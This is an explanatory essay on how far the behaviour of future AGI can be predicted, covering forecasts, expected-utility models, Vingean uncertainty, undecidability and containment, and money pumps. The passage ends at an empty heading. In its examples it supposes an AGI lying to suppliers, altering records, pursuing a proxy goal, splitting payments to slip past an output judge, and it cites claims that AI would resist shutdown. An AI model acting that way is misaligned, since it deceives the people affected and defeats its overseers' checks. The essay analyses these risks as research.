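# Predicting the behaviour of future AGI systems: how far it is possible and which models can be relied on

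## What it means to predict the behaviour of an AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system roughly as capable as humans, or more so, across scientific, economic, political and other cognitive tasks. Most researchers think that nobody has built one yet, but people already make claims about how AGI will behave, such as that it will seek power or resist attempts to correct it. Some of these claims come from formal models of a rational agent, and others from experiments on current systems. How reliable a claim is depends on the model behind it and on exactly what it predicts.

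In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) writes that people could prepare for AGI if they knew what it would be like, but that it is hard to speculate with confidence about systems that do not exist. He thinks the attempt is still worth making because of how humanity has handled earlier technologies. For example, the first nuclear bomb was dropped in 1945, but scientists took decades to understand the possibility of nuclear winter, and by 1986 the world held about 64,000 warheads.

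Bales deliberately uses a weak definition of AGI. A system qualifies if it handles creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks in a way even roughly comparable to humans. He does not assume that general intelligence is a single thing, since there may just be a set of separate skills. Comparisons then become vague when one being is better at some skills and worse at others, though sometimes the gap is clear, as between humans and chickens. AGI in his sense need not exceed humans by such a wide margin. It may still be worse than people at some things, so a forecaster has to account for its mistakes as well as its skill.

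Forecasters in 2026 disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median among superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, was 2047. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026); in December 2025 he had said five to ten. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5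 Timelines Update*, 2026). In a small October survey by Cybernews, 22.3% of the 103 researchers said AGI was already here (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Differing definitions explain only part of the spread. The institute's definition requires AGI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is fairly close to automating all white-collar work, yet the two forecasts are about twenty years apart. 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and found none of them especially reliable.

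### Five things one might predict

Predicting when AGI will arrive does not tell us what it will do. Suppose a furniture maker puts an AGI in charge of purchasing. The system reads offers, negotiates with suppliers, signs contracts and pays invoices. Someone who asks what it will do could mean any of five things.

| What one predicts | For the purchasing AGI | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
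| A single action | On Tuesday it will order 4,000 litres of varnish from the supplier in Leeds | Any other varnish order on Tuesday, or none |
| The outcome of many actions | By December the firm will pay less for the materials in each chair than it did under human buyers | An equal or higher materials bill per chair in December |
| A general tendency | It will usually keep more stock and more spare suppliers than current orders need | Lean stocks in most months; one lean month proves little |
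| A conditional claim | If its goal is the lowest recorded cost, it will accept worse timber wherever the records leave quality out | A system with that goal that turns the worse timber down |
| A range of behaviours ruled out | It will never pay more for identical goods on identical terms | One such payment |

The varnish order is the hardest of these to predict, and about the least useful. Predicting it requires knowing Tuesday's offers, what the AGI believes about them and how it weighs price against delivery, yet the firm's owner hardly cares which supplier it picks. The owner cares about December's bill, which can be easier to forecast because many different sequences of orders lead to a lower bill, and the forecaster need not know which one the AGI will take. But a forecast of a lower bill leaves out how the AGI will save the money, which might be by patient negotiation or by lying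 to suppliers.

A claim about a tendency allows for exceptions, so nobody can check it unless it includes a frequency. "Usually", for example, could mean 60% of the time or 90%.

Conditional claims are common in writing about AGI, and it is easy to read too much into them. Say a forecaster is 90% sure that an AGI with the goal of lowest recorded cost would take the worse timber, and 30% sure that this AGI has that goal. The product, 27%, is the probability that it has the goal and takes the timber. The overall probability that it takes the timber also includes the chance that it does so for some other reason, which can't be worked out from the conditional claim. The claim is still useful, because the firm can respond to it by adding timber quality to its records without first finding out what the AGI's goal is.

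Anyone who has to vouch for the system's safety will want predictions that it will never do certain things. These are hard to defend because they cover every situation the AGI will meet, including those nobody has thought of. A prediction limited to contracts under £10,000, or to the present suppliers, is easier to defend.

In all five cases, adding detail to a prediction makes it less likely to be true. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He still thinks it is valuable to work things out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely. A full story about the purchasing AGI's first year could be worth reading carefully even if its probability is only 2%.

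### Expected utility

Much of the theory about AGI starts from expected utility (EU), partly because of an argument that other agents could exploit any system that did not act as if it maximised EU. The idea extends a sum that gamblers do. Bales's example is a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weight each payoff by its chance, add the results, and the bet has an expected value of £3:

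0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3

To get from this to a general theory of decisions, one has to replace both the pounds and the chances. Money is not all that matters, so the theory uses utilities, numbers that represent how desirable an agent finds each outcome. And agents seldom know the objective chances, so it uses credences, probabilities that represent how strongly the agent believes something. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

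EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) × U(sₐ)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, Cr(s) is the agent's credence that the world is in state *s*, and U(sₐ) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* in state *s*. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest total over all possible states.

In an example with invented numbers, an AGI chooses between a cheap and an expensive varnish supplier for a firm. It has a credence of 0.10 that the cheap supplier will deliver late and 0.01 that the expensive one will. It assigns a utility of 100 to cheap varnish on time and 92 to expensive varnish on time. A late delivery stops the production line, which lowers either utility by 100. The cheap supplier then has an expected utility of 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 = 90, and the expensive one 0.99 × 92 + 0.01 × (−8) = 91, so the AGI chooses the expensive supplier. If the firm keeps a week's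 spare varnish, a late delivery lowers the utility by only 60. The expected utilities become 94 for the cheap supplier and 91.4 for the expensive one, so the AGI chooses the cheap supplier.

So a forecaster cannot predict from the formula alone which supplier will get the order. The forecaster also needs the utilities and the AGI's own credences, since a false belief about the cheap supplier would affect the choice as much as a true one.

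### As-if models and models of mechanism

The claim that an AGI will maximise expected utility has two readings. On the stronger one, which describes the system's internal mechanism, the system contains an explicit credence function and an explicit utility function, calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the highest. On the weaker, "as-if" reading, the system chooses as if it did this, whatever computation it actually performs. Bales adopts the as-if reading because, he argues, which of the two is true makes no difference to prediction.

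People routinely treat companies as if they had intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether companies actually have them, as Fourie (2026) recounts in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Velasquez holds that only individual people literally have intentions and that groups have them at most in an as-if sense, while List considers firms, courts and states to be real goal-directed agents. On either view, a varnish salesman can expect a furniture maker to take the lower of two otherwise equal bids.

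Bales's point holds as long as the as-if model is right about every situation one wants to predict. Usually, though, people have checked the model only against situations they have seen. Suppose the purchasing AGI scores each offer by its resemblance to offers that human buyers accepted in the past. Those buyers mostly chose low prices, so the system ordinarily buys as if it minimised cost. If a new supplier offers good varnish at a tenth of the going rate, a true cost-minimiser would accept, but this system may well refuse because no past buyer accepted anything like it.

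The problem here is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people trained or observed a system and those it meets later. Someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted the refusal, but the as-if model alone was not enough to tell where it would stop working. This matters a great deal for an AGI because the situations people most want to know about, such as its having far more authority than before, are ones in which nobody has yet observed it.

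Forecasts of what AI can do may already suffer from a milder version of the same problem. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from benchmarks badly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than a benchmark. He attributes part of the gap to benchmark designers favouring tasks that a machine can mark as success or failure, since much real work can't be marked this way. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published the same detail, so the size of the gap across the industry remains uncertain.

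### Four tests of a reliable model

We can rely on a model of AGI to the extent that it rules something out, its assumptions plausibly hold for the future system, its answer stays the same when its simplifications are changed, and its earlier predictions came true. Forecasts of AI progress are good for practising these tests because some of them can already be compared with what happened.

A model that rules nothing out can never be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone prepare. "The purchasing AGI will pursue its goals effectively" fits every order the system could place until someone specifies the goals. The varnish calculation does rule something out, but only once the numbers are filled in.

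When the system does not yet exist, we have to use judgement to decide whether the assumptions hold. A model of human buyers might assume that they tire and stay loyal to suppliers they know. It could predict people's behaviour very well and still be useless for an AGI. Bales has a similar worry about a well-known model by Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by 2052. He suspects that we learn less about the future from such models than about their assumptions, for example about how the computing power used in training relates to performance.

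Every model is a simplification, and a false assumption does no harm if the answer would be much the same without it. This can be tested by changing the assumption and running the model again. Bales expects any model of AGI to miss important considerations, which is part of why he would use several side by side. But agreement between several versions of a model can mislead if they all share the part that is wrong.

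This may have happened to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland. In August 2026 it estimated when AI would be good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The group made the estimate in three ways, anchoring its model to the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, to how much AI speeds up programmers, or to AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the group took as a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. It remained very uncertain, and acknowledged that its existing views might have biased its choice of parameters.

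Three months later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues interpreted its estimates as implying that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The three anchors had varied the level of capability at which coding becomes automatic but left most of the rest of the model unchanged, so their agreement was weak evidence about the rest. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the speed-up was that large. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the evidence METR saw often had more than one plausible interpretation.

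Track records are the most direct test of forecasters, and few do well on it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most. Their skill carried over poorly from geopolitics to AI, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of AGI. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. All these forecasts concern how fast capabilities grow, and someone could get that right and still be wrong about what a capable system will do. Even a long run of correct predictions about behaviour would come from systems weaker than AGI, and would support a prediction about the purchasing AGI only to the extent that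 it shares whatever made those systems predictable.

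## Predicting a system more capable than the predictor

An AGI might become more capable than the people trying to predict it, and some researchers think this alone makes prediction impossible. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof. He wants to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals, meaning what it wants for its own sake. The proof has four steps:

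1. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions.
3. A person who could make the same decisions would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

The definition restricts the proof to systems smarter than everyone. Bales's weak definition of AGI also covers systems about as capable as a person, and the proof does not apply to those.

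Whether someone who can predict a system's decisions could also make them, as the proof requires, depends on how they predict. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, asks whether someone could work through the program of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, on paper. That person would get every move right without becoming a strong chess player in any ordinary sense, though even one move would take impossibly long. More practically, the furniture maker could run a second copy of its purchasing AGI on Tuesday's offers and read off the varnish order before the original places it. The copy would need the same inputs and no fresh randomness. Nothing in the proof excludes this method, so the proof applies only to unaided people with limited time.

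The proof establishes at most that no unaided person can predict every one of a superintelligence's decisions exactly and in advance. Someone might still predict most of them. For example, a buyer with thirty years in the trade might foresee 95 of an AGI's next 100 varnish orders, because most orders are obvious.

This affects only one of the five kinds of prediction, that of a single action, and only if the forecaster claims to be always right. A forecaster can correctly predict the outcome of many actions, a general tendency, what would happen under a given condition, or which behaviours are ruled out, without knowing any particular action. Yampolskiy concedes that "better-than-random statistical analysis" remains possible, and he quotes people who go much further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of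 the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to behave in some ways as economic rationality would suggest. Yampolskiy himself ends by predicting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which are goals an agent pursues because they serve its other goals.

Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible forever, but this does not follow from the proof. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that a properly working chess program will never move a bishop along a file, however strong the program is and however little they understand its play. Ruling out harm by an AGI is far harder, but Yampolskiy would need a further argument to show that it is impossible.

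### Vingean uncertainty

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, noticed that authors get stuck when they try to portray an intelligence greater than their own. Vinge's principle, as Arbital formulates it, is that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Someone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. The programmers of a superhuman chess machine therefore cannot predict its exact moves unaided, but they can be more confident that it will win as they improve it. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions and being fairly sure of their outcome.

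Chess ratings put numbers on the outcome. The Elo system rates players by their past results and predicts the stronger player's expected score E from the rating gap D:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With no rating gap, the expected score E is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and with a gap of 800 it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. A score of 0.99 could mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games.

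As the rating gap between two chess players widens, the weaker player foresees fewer of the stronger player's moves. A player who foresaw every move of an opponent rated 800 points higher could play those moves too, and the gap would soon shrink. No comparable formula describes how quickly prediction gets worse as the gap widens, and some moves, such as recapturing a queen, stay easy to guess at any gap.

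A spectator can be confident that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves, because the spectator knows that it selects moves in order to win and is good at it. Suppose the spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves at every turn, and someone builds a second machine that picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about the next move of either machine, but should bet on Deep Blue and against the random machine. A move that the spectator thought unlikely is probably good if Deep Blue plays it, but probably a blunder if the random machine does.

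### What carries over from chess to AGI

In chess, the goal is known, the rules are fixed and all legal moves can be listed. Someone forecasting the behaviour of an AGI in charge of purchasing has none of these advantages.

Predicting the outcome depends most on knowing the system's goal. Suppose a spectator is 70% sure that a chess machine rated 800 points above its opponent is trying to win, and 30% sure that it is trying, equally skilfully, to lose. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, and would stay at about 0.70 if the machine were even stronger. So extra capability makes the outcome more predictable only to the extent that the forecaster knows the goal, and an AGI's goal may be hard to find out. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its makers assume that it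 has learned to solve labyrinths, until it gets some red paint and starts painting the floor. Some predictions, such as that the system will seek resources, may hold even if the goal is unknown, but the analogy with chess does not support them.

Skill alone doesn't determine the result when the rules aren't fixed. An Elo rating is informative because the next game has the same rules as the earlier ones, whereas a firm's purchasing conditions can change: timber prices, for example, can double in a year. The purchasing AGI could then do its job superbly and still leave the firm with a higher bill than it had under human buyers. We can predict only that the firm will pay less than human buyers would have paid in the same market. This prediction is weaker and harder to check, since nobody observes what the human buyers would have paid.

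Giving a system more possible actions may make it more likely to succeed, because it has more ways to reach its goal. But it also makes the side effects much harder to foresee. Deep Blue can win only by moving pieces on a board. An AGI whose goal is to lower a firm's recorded timber bill could negotiate, buy stolen timber or alter the records, and it might do something nobody at the firm has thought of.

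Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Tic-tac-toe is narrow enough to avoid this problem because people can play it perfectly too. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays it. But the program runs on a physical computer, and it would have options outside the game if it could use its transistors as a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

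In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the system's strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lack the facts that explain why it works.

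An agent no smarter than people can also surprise them by searching among options that humans tend to overlook. Uncontainability is therefore a concern even for an AGI of roughly human ability, to which Yampolskiy's proof does not apply. The concern is more serious in domains that people understand less well. People understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. They understand human psychology much less well, so the furniture maker should expect more surprises in how its AGI persuades suppliers than in how it uses varnish.

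This makes it hard to rule behaviours out. The physicist Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, notes that experts have often wrongly declared that machines would never do things such as beat a top professional at Go. He is highly confident of only two such limits: no machine will break the laws of physics, and none will compute a function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. These limits are probably real, but they don't rule out any behaviour that would worry a furniture maker. The firm can do better by limiting results instead of listing forbidden methods. If the bank rejects any payment above £10,000, the firm doesn't have to imagine every reason the AGI might have for making one, though it does have to trust the bank's controls.

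### The argument from undecidability

Some researchers argue that the theory of computation makes AGI unpredictable, whether or not it is smarter than its makers. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

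*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to AI safety. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that first runs T in isolation from the world and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts, so the checker would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and concludes that nobody can guarantee to contain it.

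*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, seems right about the logic. It explains that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but developers want to know about one particular program, which they can build with checking in mind. Similarly, people proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a system meant to deal with epidemics and poverty could not be restricted in this way. But it is not obvious that solving hard problems requires running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation,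 but CSER points out that people choose what to compute for reasons. CSER also grants that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

Fox objects that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs for given inputs. He thinks that whether a machine is contained also depends on how it computes. For example, it might leak a secret to anyone watching its memory by writing the secret there and then erasing it, without ever outputting it. If so, Rice's theorem alone cannot show that containment is undecidable, although Fox suspects that it is. This objection does not help forecasters much, because they mostly want to know what an AGI will do, and the theorem still applies to properties of that kind.

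*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes how one might build a checkable system from parts with proven properties and make sure that it always halts. An ordinary neural network that takes a fixed-length input and runs for a fixed number of steps always halts, so one could in principle test it on every possible input. This is infeasible in practice because even a 125-character purchase order, at eight bits per character, allows 2^1000, or about 10^301, different inputs. A method that needs less computation is to add a second program, a "judge", that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default.

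The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. It is easy to write a judge that stops payments above £10,000, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably detects every attempt to mislead a supplier. Melo and colleagues also warn in their 2024 preprint that the guarantee may no longer hold when someone runs the model in a loop, as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge assesses only one output at a time. A cap on the number of steps ensures that the loop ends, but six payments of £9,000 would still each get past the judge.

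In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that a certificate for one finite system stops being valid when the system rewrites itself. He applies Rice's theorem again and concludes that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system's next version will stay safe. This result, too, leaves open the possibility of proofs in particular cases, so developers could build an AGI that installs only those changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts such methods as sacrifices, because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness, and his definition of a true AGI requires the capacity for open-ended self-modification, which Bales's definition does not.

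The argument still appears in journals. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) infer from the halting problem that any AI expressive enough to be an AGI will behave unpredictably, so perfect alignment is unattainable. CSER's reply applies to them too. Undecidability concerns procedures that must be right in every case, so none of these results prevents a forecaster from being 99% confident that a particular AGI will stay within some limit.

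### AGI as a complex system

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without theorems. Minai expects any AGI to be a complex adaptive system, one whose many interacting parts keep changing in response to their surroundings. Its behaviour will emerge from the interaction between its internal state and an equally complicated world, so nobody can anticipate every situation it will meet or what it will do there. Its values may also change as it learns, so tests before release guarantee little about its behaviour years later.

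However, people can often predict a system's large-scale behaviour even when they cannot predict its details. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to find out exactly what will happen is to run the whole process, but Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict the overall pattern while ignoring the small-scale details. People may likewise be able to predict December's materials bill, which adds up thousands of orders, but they are less likely to be able to predict a single ruinous contract, because it is one of the details.

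Minai also thinks some prediction is possible. He thinks developers can achieve "bounded alignment", in which an AGI's behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, as with well-behaved people and trained animals. Bounded alignment is a general tendency, and someone would still have to predict that a given AGI will have it. He expects this to be harder than with animals. People understand why a bee stings when swatted, because they also fight back when attacked, but an AGI would not share their biology and might not share their drives. He therefore proposes making AGIs more like animals and teaching them values in stages from the start of training.

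I find this the most persuasive part of Minai's case, but it depends on how he pictures AGI. He defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, and he expects AGIs to learn continuously and to have drives such as self-preservation. A purchasing system that stops learning after training and has no such drives could still count as AGI in Bales's sense. Its environment would be as complicated as Minai supposes, but its values would not drift through learning.

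### The prediction problem

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI safety researchers have wrongly put the alignment problem, how to build AI whose values match ours, ahead of the "prediction problem". The prediction problem is how to tell whether a system's behaviour will lead to outcomes in some target set, such as those in which humanity survives. They argue that solving the alignment problem presupposes a solution to this one. In their view, appealing to the system's utility function does not help. If the function merely summarises what the system does, people must know the behaviour before they can know the function. If the system acquires the function in training, they must find out what it actually learned. Engineers could avoid both difficulties by writing the function by hand, but nobody knows how to do this for the kinds of system most likely to become AGI.

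They are right that nobody can know a system is aligned without predicting something about it, but this does not mean that prediction has to come before alignment. They grant that a reliable way of specifying an AI's utility function would bring us close to solving the prediction problem, so progress on alignment would also be progress on prediction. The predictions they need are also about outcomes, and Vingean uncertainty does not rule out predicting those.

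They also argue that the prediction problem may have no solution. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of what it will decide before it has deliberated. If a simple procedure could establish with certainty that an AGI would act safely, the AGI could apply the procedure to itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. This would contradict the assumption, so no such procedure can exist.

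But an AGI whose output must pass a judge, as Melo and colleagues describe, can be certain before it deliberates that it will emit nothing the judge rejects, even though it does not yet know what it will decide. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves accept that the argument does not rule out predictions that claim only high probability. For example, people can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

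They have two reasons to be uneasy about relying on probabilities. One is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, according to which a good controller of a system must be a model of it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer that an adequate controller for an AGI would be about as complex as the AGI, and perhaps as dangerous. This seems too strong, because a controller needs to model only what affects the result it controls. To enforce its payment limit, the bank needs to know the amount of each payment but nothing else about the AGI.

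Their other reason is harder to answer. Because so much is at stake, they want probabilistic predictions that are provably accurate to within a stated margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to make them for systems likely to have general intelligence. If someone tells the furniture maker that its AGI is 99% likely to obey the law this year, the firm cannot yet tell whether 80% would be a better estimate.

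## The argument that AGI will act as if it maximises expected utility

Some researchers hope to predict an AGI's behaviour before anyone has observed one, by working out what all competent agents must have in common. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote in 2008 that a system can always represent its preferences by a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, later argued that many mathematical results point to expected utility (EU) and that no rival has comparable support. The philosopher Elliott Thornley writes in *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) that people who use the argument typically infer that advanced AI will gather resources and resist being shut down.

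Bales makes the argument precise by giving it two premises:

1. *Exploitability.* For each axiom of EU theory, one can show that an agent that violates it would accept a series of trades ending in a sure loss. Philosophers call such a series a money pump.
2. *Avoidance.* AGI will not be exploitable in this way.

If both premises are true, AGI will satisfy the axioms, and a mathematical result called a representation theorem then implies that it will act as if it maximises EU. Bales's separate third premise is that knowing this would help predict what an AGI does. He rejects the first two premises but thinks weaker versions of them may still be true.

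### The four axioms

The axioms concern an agent's preferences between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 0.9 chance of varnish on time and a 0.1 chance of varnish a week late. Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, so an AGI prefers A to B if it would pick A when offered both. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it prefers A or is indifferent. The expression pA + (1 − p)C is the prospect that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In the table, p and q are strictly between 0 and 1.

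| Axiom | Condition | A purchasing AGI that violates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A | It cannot rank a cheap supplier against a clean one, and does not find them equally good either |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | It prefers ash to oak, beech to ash, and oak to beech |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p and q, pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C | It turns down any saving that adds the slightest risk of a factory fire |
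| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p and C | It prefers varnish from Leeds to varnish from Hull, but reverses this if a strike might stop both deliveries |

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof of the best-known representation theorem. It states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

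We can work out an AGI's utilities from its choices between gambles. Suppose we give cheap varnish on time a utility of 100 and cheap varnish delivered late a utility of 0. To find the AGI's utility for expensive varnish on time, we offer it a choice between that and a gamble on the other two outcomes, and vary the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 92% chance of cheap varnish on time, its utility for expensive varnish on time is 92. Completeness ensures that the AGI can compare every gamble we offer, and continuity ensures that it is indifferent at some probability between 0% and 100%. Transitivity and independence ensure that the utilities we find this way also fit its choices between other gambles.

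The theorem gives no reason to expect that an AGI's preferences will satisfy the axioms. The money pumps are meant to provide one.

### How a money pump works

Suppose the purchasing AGI prefers ash to oak, beech to ash, and oak to beech, and would pay a penny each time to swap its timber for one it prefers. It starts with a load of oak and £1.00, and a trader offers it three swaps at a penny each.

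| After | Timber | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Oak | £1.00 |
| First trade | Ash | £0.99 |
| Second trade | Beech | £0.98 |
| Third trade | Oak | £0.97 |

The AGI accepts each trade because it prefers the new timber enough to pay a penny for it. After three trades, it has the oak it started with and three fewer pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

This simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the AGI knows about all three offers, it can reason backwards from the last one. It would trade beech for oak at the end, so taking the beech would mean ending up with oak and less money. It would therefore rather stop at ash, having paid one penny for a timber it prefers to oak.

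The philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that works on agents with foresight, which he presents in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022). In timber terms, the trader announces three offers in advance, and the first one that the AGI accepts ends the trading:

1. Pay a penny and keep the oak.
2. Swap the oak for beech.
3. Swap the oak for ash.

If the AGI reached the third offer, it would accept, because it prefers ash to oak. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between beech and ash, and would take the beech. So at the first offer it is choosing between ending up with beech and paying a penny to end up with oak. It prefers the oak, so it pays, although it could have kept the oak for nothing by refusing every offer. If the preferences are strong enough that small payments don't change them, Gustafsson can extend the scheme until the agent pays over a million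 dollars at the start.

A similar pump works against an AGI that violates independence. Suppose the AGI prefers varnish from Leeds to varnish from Hull. But when there is a 50% chance of a strike that would stop either delivery, it prefers to have ordered from Hull. It holds a Hull contract, and a broker offers to make the contract unchangeable for £1. If the AGI refuses and no strike occurs, the broker will offer to exchange Hull for Leeds for free. The AGI knows it would accept, so refusing now amounts to ordering from Leeds with a 50% chance of a strike. It prefers the Hull contract even at a cost of £1, so it pays. It could have had the same contract for nothing by refusing both offers.

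### Why continuity has no money pump

Gustafsson gives the example of someone who likes two candy bars better than one, and either better than sudden death, but who will not accept any risk of death for the second candy bar. This person violates continuity. Bales shows what a trader could do with such an agent. Let A be the best outcome, B the middle one and C the disaster, and suppose the agent prefers B to every gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Let A⁻ be A with a penny less. If the agent still prefers A⁻ to B, then by transitivity

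A ≻ A⁻ ≻ pA + (1 − p)C for every p between 0 and 1

So the agent will pay one penny to avoid a 10%, 1% or 0.1% risk of the disaster, and the price stays the same as the risk shrinks towards zero.

It may be odd for an agent to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, but this is not a sure loss, because the agent gets rid of a real risk each time it pays. Bales calls it "quasi-exploitation", and Gustafsson describes his own argument for continuity as "almost" a money-pump argument. Gustafsson still finds it compelling that a rational agent would not pay in this way, though he admits that this may be less obvious than the claim that a rational agent would not accept a sure loss.

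Bales doubts that AGI would have to avoid quasi-exploitation. An AGI built to promote wellbeing might count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It would then assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it, however small. But such a system would not be easy to cheat. If a stranger promised it infinite value in return for £100, it would have to consider that the stranger might be lying and that the £100 might do more for its goal elsewhere.

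The first premise is therefore false, or at least unsupported. Bales thinks it is worth considering whether to keep continuity anyway, as a simplifying assumption that no money pump supports. Mathematicians have also modelled agents without continuity, and even without both continuity and completeness, but he worries that these models allow so much behaviour that they would predict little.

The failure of continuity makes little difference to a forecaster. An AGI that will accept no extra risk of fire at all will make the same choice as one that considers a fire a trillion times worse than any overpriced order, unless the options differ in their risk of fire by less than about one in a trillion. Nobody can estimate such risks that finely, so an ordinary EU model with a very large penalty for fire would predict both systems about equally well.

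### The dispute over completeness

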